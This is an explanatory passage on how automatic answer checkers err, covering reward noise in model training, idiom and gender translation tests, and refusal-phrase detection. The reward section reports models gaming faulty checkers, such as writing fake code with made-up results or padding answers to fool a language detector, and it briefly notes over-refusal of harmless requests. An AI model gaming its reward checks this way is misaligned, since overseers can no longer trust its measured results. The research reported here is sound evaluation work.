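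The main cause also differed from Xin's. It was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference, and formatting came second. Removing stray spaces and full stops is still worth doing first because it is easy, but it would leave many of these false rejections uncorrected.

### When the checker supplies the reward

Developers also use answer checkers to train models. The model writes several answers to a problem, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A common method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

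Suppose a model writes four answers, two of them correct, and the checker rejects one of the correct ones because of its format. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the accepted answer a training signal of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training therefore discourages the rejected correct answer as much as the wrong ones. If the checker had rejected both correct answers, all four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

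A model can learn to avoid a form of correct answer that the checker always rejects, but it can't do anything about random rejections. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both cases on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is always known. They added deliberate faults to a perfect checker and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved after training. Before training, both solved about 20% or fewer.

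| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a certain LaTeX marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that lack this marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
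| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the checker rejected a particular format, training was slower at first because the model had to stop using that format before it received ordinary rewards. Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic false rejection delays training but leads to a similar final result. That holds for Qwen, but OLMo finished 9 points lower when it had to adopt the marker and more than 13 points lower with random rejections. False rejection can therefore make the final result much worse, at least within 500 training steps.

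In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. At first nearly all correct answers failed, but Qwen soon learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo instead filled its answers with repeated English words, which kept the language detector from classifying them as English.

By the end of such a run, the measured false rejection rate can be close to zero because the model no longer writes the rejected form, so a developer who checked only the final outputs would see nothing wrong with the checker. The damage depends on whether anyone needed that form. Losing a LaTeX marker hardly matters, but a translation model trained with a list that omits the Mexican number format would learn not to use that format, even for Mexican readers.

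False acceptances did more harm because the model could learn to cause them. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50, which left the model little to learn from. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, although the model still did the arithmetic. When "python" was rewarded, the model wrote lines that looked like program code, followed by a made-up result, and lost the ability to solve the problems.

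A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can still make training worse. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, probably because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions got worse during training at every tolerance except 0.0001, the tolerance of the checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000. At that tolerance, the model stopped improving too early.

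Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and similarly concluded that the effect on training depends less on how often a checker is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it.

According to one analysis in the review, random errors multiply the strength of the training signal by 1 − *r* − *a*, the same quantity that appears in the correction of a pass rate. If *r* is 30% and *a* is 10%, the model learns at 60% of the normal rate. If the quantity is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. Experimental results partly match this formula. One Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed at a 30% error rate, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

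Gupta and Joshi also find that most errors by rule-based answer checkers are false rejections, which usually do less harm in training than false acceptances that the model can exploit. False rejections still do measurable harm. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a small language model that rechecked every rejected answer. The trained model averaged 54.5% over four benchmarks with rechecking and 51.8% without it.

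Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark whose answers are hard to check, where the score rose by 10 points. The average change on the other three was only 0.2 points. But Xu and colleagues scored those three with the original rule-based checker, so any additional correct answers written in forms it rejects would not have counted.

The evidence that models recover from false rejection comes mostly from one model family. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Other models may recover less well, given OLMo's losses in the table above.

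## A desired and an undesired answer compared by similarity

Idioms have no rule, as mathematics does, for deciding whether two different-looking answers are equal, so Ferrando and colleagues used contrastive pairs, each with a desired answer and an undesired one, the foil. When they checked the results by hand, they found that more than half of the German answers that had been marked correct were wrong.

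### Writing the two answers

The same language model that wrote the lists, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote both answers, but from different prompts. The prompt for the foil casts the model as a literal translator and gives it only the idiom. The prompt for the desired answer casts it as a translator of idioms, gives it a whole sentence and asks for the idiom's figurative meaning, because the sentence helps the model recognise that meaning. Both prompts contain worked examples. The German ones include these:

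| Idiom | Foil, written from the idiom alone | Desired answer, written from the idiom in a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| break a leg | "brich dir ein Bein" and three variants of it | "viel Glück" (good luck), "viel Erfolg" (every success), "du schaffst das" (you can do it) and two others |
| hit the ground running | "im Laufen hinfallen" (to fall over while running) and three similar phrases | "voller Begeisterung angehen" (to tackle with enthusiasm), "hart und erfolgreich arbeiten" (to work hard and successfully) and one other |

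The prompts ask for several alternatives, but the published decision rule uses only one desired answer and one foil.

The examples in the second row are rather loose. To "hit the ground running" means to make a fast, successful start, which isn't the same as working hard, and a word-for-word German translation wouldn't mention falling over. This looseness matters less than it would in a list, because the output only has to be closer to one answer than to the other.

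### Why the foil has to be the expected mistake

A foil catches only outputs that resemble it. Suppose the foil for "over the moon" in Spanish were "muy triste" (very sad), which is wrong but which a system is unlikely to write. The program would then compare the literal translation "sobre la luna" with the desired meaning, "very excited", and with "very sad". It resembles neither, so it could easily pass.

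A literal translation was a sensible choice of undesired answer for the systems of 2023, because most of them tended to translate idioms word for word. *Evaluating Machine Translation Performance on Chinese Idioms with a Blacklist Method* (2017) relies on the same expectation, but it looks for single words that indicate a literal translation.

Newer systems often make mistakes other than translating literally. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation*, Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025) had people classify 900 English translations of Chinese idioms by nine systems. Of the 452 faulty translations, 90 were literal, 128 gave a wrong meaning, 105 translated only part of the idiom and 74 left its meaning out. The rest had other faults or several at once. Google Translate still produced many literal translations, but the errors of GPT-4 and GPT-4o were mostly wrong or partial meanings. A literal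 foil would therefore match only about a fifth of the faulty translations in this collection, and a smaller share of those by the strongest systems.

Sometimes the literal translation is also correct. One foil in the German prompt is "alle Eier in einen Korb legen", for "put all your eggs in one basket". German speakers use that expression too, especially about investments, so the test could fail a good translation for matching it. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) avoided this problem by including an English idiom in their collection only if the other language had an equivalent that differed from the literal translation.

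### The decision rule

The program can't simply compare the whole output with each stored answer, because most of the sentence has nothing to do with the idiom. It also doesn't know which words of the output translate the idiom. It therefore tries every possible position:

1. Count the words in the desired answer. "Muy emocionado" has two.
2. Cut the output into every sequence of two neighbouring words.
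3. Use an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, to represent the desired answer and each sequence. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers.
4. Keep the highest similarity between the desired answer and any of the sequences.
5. Do the same for the foil. "Sobre la luna" has three words, so the output is now cut into sequences of three.
6. Pass the output if the desired answer's highest similarity is at least as high as the foil's.

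With *d* for the desired answer, *f* for the foil, and *g* and *h* for word sequences as long as *d* and *f*, the output passes if

max sim(*g*, *d*) ≥ max sim(*h*, *f*).

Suppose the source is "He was over the moon about his new job" and the output is "Estaba sobre la luna con su nuevo trabajo". The output contains seven two-word sequences and six three-word sequences. One of the three-word sequences, "sobre la luna", is identical to the foil and so has the maximum similarity of 1. None of the two-word sequences means anything like "muy emocionado", so the output correctly fails.

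The table shows this output and four others. All similarities except the 1.00s are invented for illustration.

| Output | Highest similarity to "muy emocionado" | Highest similarity to "sobre la luna" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estaba muy emocionado con su nuevo trabajo (very excited) | 1.00 | 0.30 | Pass, correctly |
| Estaba sobre la luna con su nuevo trabajo (literal) | 0.30 | 1.00 | Fail, correctly |
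| Estaba en el séptimo cielo con su nuevo trabajo (in seventh heaven) | 0.40 | 0.50 | **False rejection** |
| Estaba muy nervioso por su nuevo trabajo (very nervous) | 0.65 | 0.25 | **False acceptance** |
| Tenía un nuevo trabajo (he had a new job) | 0.30 | 0.20 | **False acceptance** |

The last output leaves out the idiom. It passes because a pair of its words happens to be slightly closer to "very excited" than any three of its words are to "on the moon".

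### What the audit found

Ferrando and colleagues read 100 passes and 100 fails in each of two languages. In German, 59 of the passes and 16 of the fails were wrong. In Spanish, 50 of the passes and 11 of the fails were wrong.

The commercial system had the highest German score, with a pass rate of about 43%. If the audit's error shares hold for that system, only 41% of its passes are correct translations, and so are 16% of its fails. Its true success rate is then

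0.43 × 0.41 + 0.57 × 0.16 ≈ 0.27.

This figure has a margin of error of about 6 points because the shares come from samples of 100. The same assumption gives the false rejection and false acceptance rates. The averages in the table depend on the samples representing all the tested systems equally.

| | Measured pass rate | Estimated true rate | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
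| German, commercial system | 43% | 27% | 34% | 35% |
| German, average of seven systems | 33% | 24% | 44% | 26% |
| Spanish, commercial system | 27% | 22% | 37% | 17% |
| Spanish, average of six systems | 19% | 18% | 49% | 11% |

The pair was meant to avoid the false rejections that an incomplete list would cause, but by these estimates it still rejected between a third and a half of the correct translations. A list containing only the desired answer would probably have rejected even more, though nobody ran one on the same outputs. So the pair prevented some false rejections but left many, and it added false acceptances. The Spanish average looks accurate only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

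The estimate of 27% for the commercial system is doubtful, because the audit isn't broken down by system and a better system's passes should be right more often than average. If the false rejection and false acceptance rates were instead the same for every system, at the German averages of 44% and 26%, the correction formula for pass rates would put the commercial system at about 57%. This is probably too high, because a better system makes fewer literal mistakes, and the foil is worse at catching other kinds. The audit can therefore show that the test is unreliable, but a range of 27% to 57% for the true rate is too wide to correct the score.

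Differences between systems are also hard to interpret. With those average error rates, a true difference of 10 points between two German systems would appear as only 3 points.

### Why so many verdicts were wrong

Ferrando and colleagues suspect that many false acceptances came from source sentences that contained both the idiom and its meaning. An example would be "He was very excited, even over the moon". A literal translation, "Estaba muy emocionado, incluso sobre la luna", contains both stored answers. Both have a similarity of 1, and the rule counts the tie as a pass.

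This explanation is plausible because a language model wrote the source sentences, and such models often add a phrase that clarifies an idiom's meaning. But the researchers didn't test it, and it can't explain the false rejections. Exact ties are probably rare in other sentences, except when an idiom's two stored answers are identical, in which case every output ties and passes.

Outputs that resemble neither answer are probably a bigger problem for current systems, because the rule has to choose one of the two. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a Chinese report about a flight describes a snake on board as an uninvited guest, and the translation mentions only "the snake". A literal foil can't catch this kind of omission. If the foil caught every literal translation and half of the other faulty translations passed by chance, the false acceptance rate would be 40%, given the mix of errors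 in their collection.

A system can make fewer literal errors without becoming more accurate. In *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation*, Baziotis, Mathur and Hasler (2022) trained English-to-French models that had seen no translations of the test idioms. Replacing a tenth of the source words with random ones during training lowered one model's rate of literal errors from 48% to 37%, but it also lowered the share of words in its idiom translations that matched the human ones, from 29% to 26%. Baziotis and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to invent content. A test that measured only literal errors would have ranked this model higher.

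False rejections occur because one desired answer can't represent every good translation. A translator can replace an idiom with a plain paraphrase or another idiom. The French equivalent of "I have other fish to fry" is "d'autres chats à fouetter" (other cats to whip). If the stored desired answer were "des choses plus importantes à faire" (more important things to do), the French idiom would look more like the literal foil, "d'autres poissons à frire", than like the desired answer.

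*ACES* contains 102 idiom examples designed to test translation metrics on this difficulty. Either the reference translation or the good translation uses an idiom, and the other is a plain paraphrase. The bad translation is always literal. The reference is therefore of little use to a metric that mostly rewards similar wording.

The length of the stored answer is also a problem, because the program compares a two-word answer only with two-word pieces. It can't compare "muy emocionado" with the whole phrase "en el séptimo cielo", and at best compares it with "séptimo cielo".

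### Possible repairs

Ferrando and colleagues checked the idiom verdicts only once and did not repair the pairs, because it is less clear what to change in a pair than in a list. Their results and later studies still give some idea of which repairs would help.

The prompts already ask for alternatives, so the program could keep all of them and compare the output's highest similarity to any desired answer with its highest similarity to any foil. When an answer is added, the tester only has to read the verdicts that change, as with a list. In the example, adding "en el séptimo cielo" as a desired answer makes the program accept the third output. Adding foils helps less, because wrong meanings such as "muy nervioso" are too varied to predict before a system writes them.

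The work also grows quickly, because the test sentences contained nearly 700 different idioms and the right answers for an idiom can change with the sentence. *Large Language Models for Persian ↔ English Idiom Translation* (Rezaeimanesh, Hosseini and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) gives the example of "kept at bay", which means "under control" for an infection but "kept away" for wolves.

The program could pass an output only if its similarity to the desired answer is at least 0.6. In the example, this would catch the translation that leaves out the idiom, but "very nervous" would still pass. A minimum of 0.8 would catch both, but it would also reject more good paraphrases.

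Yang and colleagues tested limits of this kind, though without a foil. They chose the best limit for each metric on translations by older systems and applied it to translations by newer ones. They measured success with an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over good and bad translations. Calling every translation good scores 0.38. BERTScore, which also uses a neural network's representations to compare an output with a reference, scored 0.57. The best metric with a limit, MetricX-23, scored 0.61. A minimum similarity may remove some obvious mistakes, but these results suggest it won't make the test reliable.

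**Comparing only the idiom's translation.** If the program could identify which words translated the idiom, a phrase elsewhere in the sentence could no longer cause a pass. *Examining the Tip of the Iceberg* (2018) uses automatic word alignment to find these words before scoring the idiom. In the study by Yang and colleagues, people marked them instead. BERTScore ranked a random good translation above a random bad one 67% of the time when it compared whole translations, and 71% of the time when it compared only the marked words. MetricX-23 improved from 67% to 78%, but the newer MetricX-24 fell from 66% to 57%.

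Automatic alignment would probably help less than the human markings did, because it looks for corresponding words, and the individual words in a good translation of an idiom usually don't correspond to those in the original. Discarding source sentences that explain their own idiom would be an easier way to fix the problem of repeated meanings.

The program could return "undecided" when neither similarity reaches 0.6. In the example, "in seventh heaven" and the missing idiom would then be undecided, and only "very nervous" would still get a wrong verdict. The pass rate is a range until somebody reads the undecided outputs. With 300 passes, 450 fails and 250 undecided outputs, it is between 30% and 55%.

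This is worth doing only if the wrong verdicts are concentrated among the undecided outputs. A tester who has already audited 200 verdicts can check by comparing the similarities for the right verdicts with those for the wrong ones. If the two sets look alike, the encoder is the problem, and no limit will separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

### What newer studies use instead

Ferrando and colleagues considered having a language model compare the output with the stored answers, but decided against it because the model would have to run again for every system they tested. Language models have since become much cheaper, and most recent studies of idiom translation use one as a judge.

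Many of these studies store the idiom with its meaning, or the idiom alone, instead of a pair of translations. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) asks GPT-4o to score translations of Korean and Turkish idioms from 1 to 3, and in one setting includes the meaning in the prompt. A translation gets 1 point if it ignores the idiom, gets it wrong or translates it literally, 2 if it conveys the basic meaning and 3 if it is excellent. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) uses the same scale for English idioms translated into Chinese, along with a five-level one. Every kind of failure gets the lowest score, so the judge doesn't have to label an output as literal or correct when it is neither.

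*FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms and proverbs, puts such outputs in a third category, which covers literal translations and invented expressions. The other two categories are correct translations and real Persian idioms with the wrong meaning. The specification is stricter than the one for the contrastive pairs, because the model has to answer with an established Persian expression. A plain paraphrase like "very excited" would not count as correct.

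Rezaeimanesh and colleagues judge yes or no whether a translation keeps the idiom's meaning in its sentence, and treat unnatural wording separately, as a matter of fluency. They argue that idioms are too short for a translation to be partly right. That may be true of many English and Persian idioms, but the 105 partial translations in the Chinese collection are evidence against it as a general rule.

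They also found that a single stored answer can mislead a language model used as a judge. When English idioms were translated into Persian, GPT-4o accepted only translations that closely resembled the reference and rejected good rewordings. For translations from Persian into English, the reference made its scores more accurate. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 76% of translations into Persian and 71% of those into English. The annotators agreed with one another on 81% and 73%, so GPT-4o came fairly close to human agreement on a task that people also find hard.

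Other results vary with the language and the prompt. *VIVID* (2026) compared four ways of prompting a judge about Vietnamese idioms. Agreement with people was highest when the judge rated separate aspects of the answer, at 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), a judge and human raters broadly agreed on which systems were better, but the judge gave higher scores to all three closed commercial models. For Chinese idioms, Yang and colleagues got an F1 score of 0.63 from GPT-4o and 0.68 from a smaller model that they trained on human verdicts. This is better than any metric with a limit, but far from reliable.

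Quality metrics that compare a translation directly with its source do badly on idioms, though they need neither stored answers nor a judge model. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human scores for 7,530 translations of slang, idioms, poetry and literary prose between Chinese and English, then combined several measures of how well each automatic method agreed with people into one score out of 100. Metrics without a reference translation scored between 32 and 43, and a simple judge prompt scored 77. A judge that could search the web and compare translations with one another scored 80. Most of its advantage came from the search, which helps with new slang and historical allusions.

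Many of these metrics score the foil above the desired answer, even though the foil contains the mistake being tested for. Marmonier and colleagues wrote literal and idiomatic translations of English sentences in nine languages and scored both with 11 metrics and 10 language models. Most of the metrics and the smaller language models gave literal translations the higher average score in many or all of the languages. Only two versions of MetricX-24 and one language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the idiomatic translations higher on average in all nine.

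Another test used three-sentence passages in which none, one, two or all three idioms were translated literally, and checked whether each system ranked the four versions correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random, Gemma-4-31B scored above 0.9 in seven languages and 0.7 in Greek, its worst. The larger MetricX-24 model scored between 0.36 and 0.96. A tester choosing a judge could reasonably start with a model that does well on this test, but would need to check it on other mistakes too, because every wrong translation in this collection is a literal one.

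## Listing both right and wrong forms

The similarity rule for idioms has to pass or fail every output, even one that resembles neither stored answer. A test that searches the output for exact matches to known right and wrong forms can return a third verdict.

| | Wrong form found | No wrong form found |
|---|---|---|
| **Right form found** | Cannot tell | Pass |
| **No right form found** | Fail | Cannot tell |

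This design suits properties where each right form has one obvious wrong counterpart. Grammatical gender is the most studied example. The Italian translation of "I was born in Mumbai" needs "nata" if the speaker is a woman and "nato" if the speaker is a man.

### References with the gender swapped

In *Gender in Danger?*, Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) built a test set called MuST-SHE from TED talks and their Italian and French translations. It has just over 1,000 sentences per language. In a little over half of them, the right form depends on the speaker's own gender, which the words don't indicate. In the others, a word such as "she" or "mom" determines the right form.

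Each sentence comes with a correct human translation and a copy in which every gender-marked word has the opposite gender. For example, "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" (I was born and raised in Mumbai) becomes "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". When a second linguist wrote the copies independently, about 11% of them differed from the first linguist's, always because of an oversight.

Bentivogli and colleagues originally scored each output with BLEU against both versions and compared the two scores. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, pointed out that this mixes up two kinds of failure. If the reference has "stata" (been), a system can miss it by writing "andata" (gone), a different word, or "stato", which has the wrong gender. They replaced the BLEU comparison with two figures. *Term coverage* is the share of annotated words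 that appear in the output in either form. *Gender accuracy* is the share of those words that have the right gender.

Suppose a test has 1,000 annotated words. A system's output contains 420 of them in the right form and 180 in the wrong form, and the other 400 don't appear at all. Term coverage is 600/1,000 = 60%, and gender accuracy is 420/600 = 70%. (Term coverage includes wrong forms, so it isn't the share of correct outputs that the list recognises.)

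Term coverage and gender accuracy can rank systems differently. In English-to-Italian translation, a text-only system had the best overall quality and the highest term coverage, 63.8%, but its gender accuracy was only 51.5% because it had no information about who was speaking. Gaido and colleagues also trained separate speech translation models for male and female speakers, which had lower term coverage (58.0%) but higher gender accuracy (87.0%).

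Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Test Suites Task*, made a German version with 200 sentences and used it to test 11 systems at WMT 2023. Overall gender accuracy was between 74% and 80%. For sentences about the speaker, accuracy was between 84% and 100% when the speaker was a man and between 11% and 50% when the speaker was a woman. Only 23 sentences were about a female speaker, which is too few to compare the systems reliably, but all 11 favoured masculine forms. These systems are now three years old.

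Two of them show how much the ranking depends on the unmatched words. Online-W had slightly higher gender accuracy than Online-G (79.3% versus 78.9%) but lower term coverage (67.9% versus 77.1%). Online-W therefore produced the right form for about 54% of all annotated words, and Online-G for about 61%. Online-W is better only if it did well on the unmatched words.

### Whether the unmatched words are different

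Let *c* be term coverage, *a* the accuracy on matched words and *u* the accuracy on unmatched ones. The accuracy on all words is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*u*, so reporting *a* alone overstates it by

(1 − *c*)(*a* − *u*).

In the example with 1,000 words, *a* is 70% and 40% of the words are unmatched. If *u* is also 70%, there is no error. If we know nothing about *u*, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 82%.

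For many unmatched words, *u* isn't defined. Gaido and colleagues read the translations of 100 sentences by three systems and found that about a third of the unmatched cases were wrong translations, while the rest were fluent and had the right meaning. Some of these used a synonym that shows gender, and others used a construction that doesn't show it. For example, "to make sure" can be "per essere sicuro" (or "sicura"), but "per assicurarmi" is the same for everyone. Whether an output that doesn't show gender should pass depends on the specification, because it misgenders nobody but provides no evidence that the system can choose the right gender.

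In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) checked the unmatched Italian outputs of three newer systems by hand. Including those with a recognisable gender changed accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Fucci and colleagues conclude that the automatic figures are broadly reliable, which is fair for their main finding. For example, one system still used the right gender for about 13% of women and 94% of men.

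However, the changes were small partly because few words were added. The largest change was for the ZeroSwot system on male speakers, where coverage rose from 60.2% to 76.9% and accuracy from 77.9% to 80.8%, so accuracy on the added words must have been roughly 90%. A change of this size in accuracy could easily reverse the order of two similar systems.

Sometimes the unmatched outputs are completely different from the matched ones. Savoldi and colleagues also tested whether systems translating from German into English choose inclusive terms, such as "police officer", over masculine ones, such as "policeman". Their test, INES, has 162 sentences, each with one inclusive and one non-inclusive term. They then judged every unmatched output by hand. The table shows three of the 13 systems.

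| System | Term coverage | Accuracy on matched terms | Outputs without the non-inclusive term | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.8% | 65.7% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Online-A | 74.7% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 55.3% |
| AIRC | 53.7% | 37.9% | 66.7% | 59.0% |

AIRC looks worse than Online-A on matched terms, but people ranked it higher. Its percentages correspond to 87 matched outputs, of which 33 were inclusive, and 75 unmatched outputs, of which 52 were inclusive, 5 were not and 18 were translation errors. Excluding the translation errors, accuracy was 38% on the matched outputs and 91% on the unmatched ones.

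The list of non-inclusive terms was more complete than the list of inclusive ones. English has few masculine terms for a businessman but many neutral ones, such as "entrepreneur", so most outputs that contained none of the listed words were inclusive. Savoldi and colleagues therefore recommend passing every output that doesn't contain the non-inclusive term. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.98 with the human ranking, compared with 0.93 for accuracy on matched terms.

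This also passes translation errors, so AIRC's score of 66.7% is higher than its human score. Savoldi and colleagues accept this because the systems they tested made few errors overall.

A tester can find out which situation applies by reading a sample of the unmatched outputs. In the example with 1,000 words, suppose the tester reads 100 of the 400 unmatched words and finds that 85 are right. The estimated accuracy is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 85% = 76%. The small sample adds only about 3 points of uncertainty, since it affects just 40% of the words.

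### Searching only for wrong forms

The standard rule for *MT-GenEval*, another gender test, also passes any translation that contains no known wrong form. To build the test, Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) collected English sentences from Wikipedia in which the text makes a person's gender clear, and had them translated into eight languages. As in MuST-SHE, each correct reference has a counterpart with the other gender.

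Let *R* be the set of words in the correct reference, *C* the words in the counterpart and *H* the words in the output. The words found only in the counterpart are

*U* = *C* ∖ *R*,

and the output fails if *U* ∩ *H* ≠ ∅, which means that it contains at least one of them.

In one sentence, a car runs over a male librarian. The correct Spanish reference begins "El bibliotecario es luego atropellado", and the counterpart begins "La bibliotecaria es luego atropellada". *U* is {bibliotecaria, atropellada}. It doesn't include "la" because the correct reference also contains it in "la biblioteca" (the library).

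An output with "La bibliotecaria" correctly fails. But "La encargada de la biblioteca muere en un accidente" (the woman in charge of the library dies in an accident) and an empty output both pass, because they contain neither word in *U*.

Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) found in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* that empty outputs score 100% and untranslated copies of the English source score between 91% and 100%, depending on the language. They therefore added a strict version of the rule, which also requires the output to contain a word found only in the correct reference.

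Google's Gemma-3-27B model had an average accuracy of 72.8% under the original rule and 59.2% under the strict one. The 13.6-point difference comes from outputs that contained neither form. With three verdicts, those outputs are undecided, while 59.2% pass and 27.2% fail. When the prompt stated the person's gender, the original score rose by 6.5 points and the strict score by 6.0, so the choice of rule hardly affected the measured gain.

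The rule also wrongly rejects some outputs. If a French reference has "du 17 mars" and an output has "le 17 mars", the output can fail because "le" is in *U*, although the date has nothing to do with anyone's gender. Storing only the annotated words, as MuST-SHE does, avoids some of these errors but takes more work.

Currey and colleagues compared their rule with professional translators' judgements on outputs from three commercial systems. The F-score, out of 1, was 0.89 for Spanish, 0.86 for French and Portuguese, 0.84 for Arabic and Russian, 0.83 for Italian, 0.82 for German and 0.80 for Hindi.

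These figures are less impressive than they look. The translators judged about 61% of the Hindi outputs correct, so if the F-score measures how well the rule finds correct outputs, a program that marked every output correct would score about 0.76. The same program would score about 0.73 for Spanish, where the rule improves on it by much more. The human labels for Hindi are also doubtful, because the two translators often disagreed about whether even the correct reference had the right gender.

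### Formal and informal phrases

"Are you sure?" has two common German translations, the formal "Sind Sie sich sicher?" and the informal "Bist du dir sicher?". In *CoCoA-MT*, Nădejde, Currey and colleagues (2022) released a dataset of such pairs in six languages. According to *FAME-MT Dataset* (2024), which describes a later formality dataset, CoCoA-MT is distinctive because it marks the phrases that make each translation formal or informal.

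The matcher looks for these phrases and ignores outputs that contain none. For example, it would ignore "Ganz sicher?" (Quite sure?), which is natural German but contains neither form of address. It then reports the share of the remaining outputs that have the requested formality. This score, called M-Acc, corresponds to gender accuracy in MuST-SHE.

Merx and colleagues used the dataset with eight languages in 2026. They warn that a system can raise its score by avoiding a choice in difficult sentences. The share of outputs that the matcher could judge ranged from 81% in Dutch to 39% in Japanese. If only 39% of outputs can be judged and 85% of those are correct, the true accuracy across all outputs could be anywhere from 33% to 94%.

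Merx and colleagues also found a problem with one of their prompts. Instead of asking for formal language, it described a public discussion forum where two people had just met. This was meant to produce formal translations, but only 7.4% of the German outputs that could be judged were formal, compared with 100% when the prompt asked for formality directly. Germans usually address strangers online informally, so the expected answer, not the model's, was probably wrong. The researchers changed the setting to a professional conference.

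### Lists of refusal phrases

Safety researchers often check whether a chatbot has refused a request by searching its reply for a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". In tests with harmful requests, the chatbot should refuse, so a reply with none of these phrases fails. Other tests use harmless requests that sound dangerous. The chatbot should help with these, so a reply fails if it contains a listed phrase.

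The table shows invented replies to a harmless question, "How do I kill a frozen program?".

| Reply | Listed phrase? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | Yes | Fail, correctly |
| I'm sorry to hear that! Open Task Manager and choose End Task. | Yes | **False rejection** |
| Let's talk about something more pleasant. | No | **False acceptance** |
| (empty) | No | **False acceptance** |

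With a harmful request, the same mistakes have the opposite effect. An apology followed by dangerous instructions is a false acceptance, and a polite change of subject is a false rejection. An attack that makes a model produce nonsense would also appear to succeed.

A list drawn from the usual refusals of one developer's models may miss the refusals of another developer's models. The second developer's models will then look more helpful in one test and more dangerous in the other.

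Nobody can list every helpful reply, but for a single question a tester can list some likely ones, such as "Task Manager" and "Force Quit" here. The second reply would then contain both a refusal phrase and a right form, and the last two replies would contain neither. All three would be undecided instead of wrong, and a judge model or a person could read only the undecided replies. This won't help with open-ended requests such as writing a story, because no particular words are likely.

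### Giving the undecided outputs to a person

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has for years used three verdicts in a large test of translation systems. *Linguistic evaluation of German-English Machine Translation using a Test Suite* (Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with 5,560 German sentences covering 107 phenomena, most of them grammatical.

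A linguist writes or selects a sentence that is likely to cause a particular mistake, collects translations from a few systems and writes search patterns for right and wrong translations. For example, one German sentence says that last night's "Gericht" was delicious. The word can mean "dish" or "court", but here it means "dish", so a translation with "dish" passes and one with "court" fails. If an output matches neither kind of pattern, or both, the program gives a warning and a person decides. Where possible, the person also improves the patterns so that the program can handle similar outputs next time.

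In the idiom test, the same rule would have a person check any output that contains both the idiom's meaning and a literal translation, instead of passing it as a tie.

In 2019, the program gave warnings for about 10% of the material from 16 systems. A linguistics student spent about 70 hours reducing this to 3%. If the percentages refer to individual outputs, the student resolved about 6,200 of them, at about 40 seconds each. Much of this work carries over to later years. The first run in 2018 produced warnings for 10 to 45% of the outputs, depending on the system, and the 2019 run, which used the improved patterns, produced them for 8 to 28%.

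Avramidis and colleagues then removed every sentence that still had a warning for any system, which left 5,393. This meant all systems were compared on the same sentences, whereas in MuST-SHE each system's accuracy is based on the words it used. However, one system's unusual wording can remove a sentence for all the others. Losing 3% of the sentences does little harm, but the loss would have been much larger without the student's work.

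Recent editions still require manual work. Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues evaluated 39 systems from WMT 2024 in *Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation* and describe the manual effort as significant. For WMT 2025, Manakhimova, Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested ten English-to-Russian systems on only 465 items, covering 55 phenomena. The items resemble exercises for trainee translators, where a word-for-word translation is rarely the best one. Good translations of them vary more, so stored patterns will probably miss more of them and people will have to judge a larger share.

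## Asking the model to choose between given answers

Lists, contrastive pairs and search patterns are used to judge text the model wrote, so they have to handle unexpected wordings. A tester can avoid this problem, because the model writes nothing, by writing two complete answers, one right and one wrong, and checking which one the model assigns a higher probability. But this only compares two answers the tester chose, and the model might never have written either.

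Translation researchers call this method *contrastive evaluation*. It differs from the idiom test with contrastive pairs, which judges the system's own output.

### Comparing two probabilities

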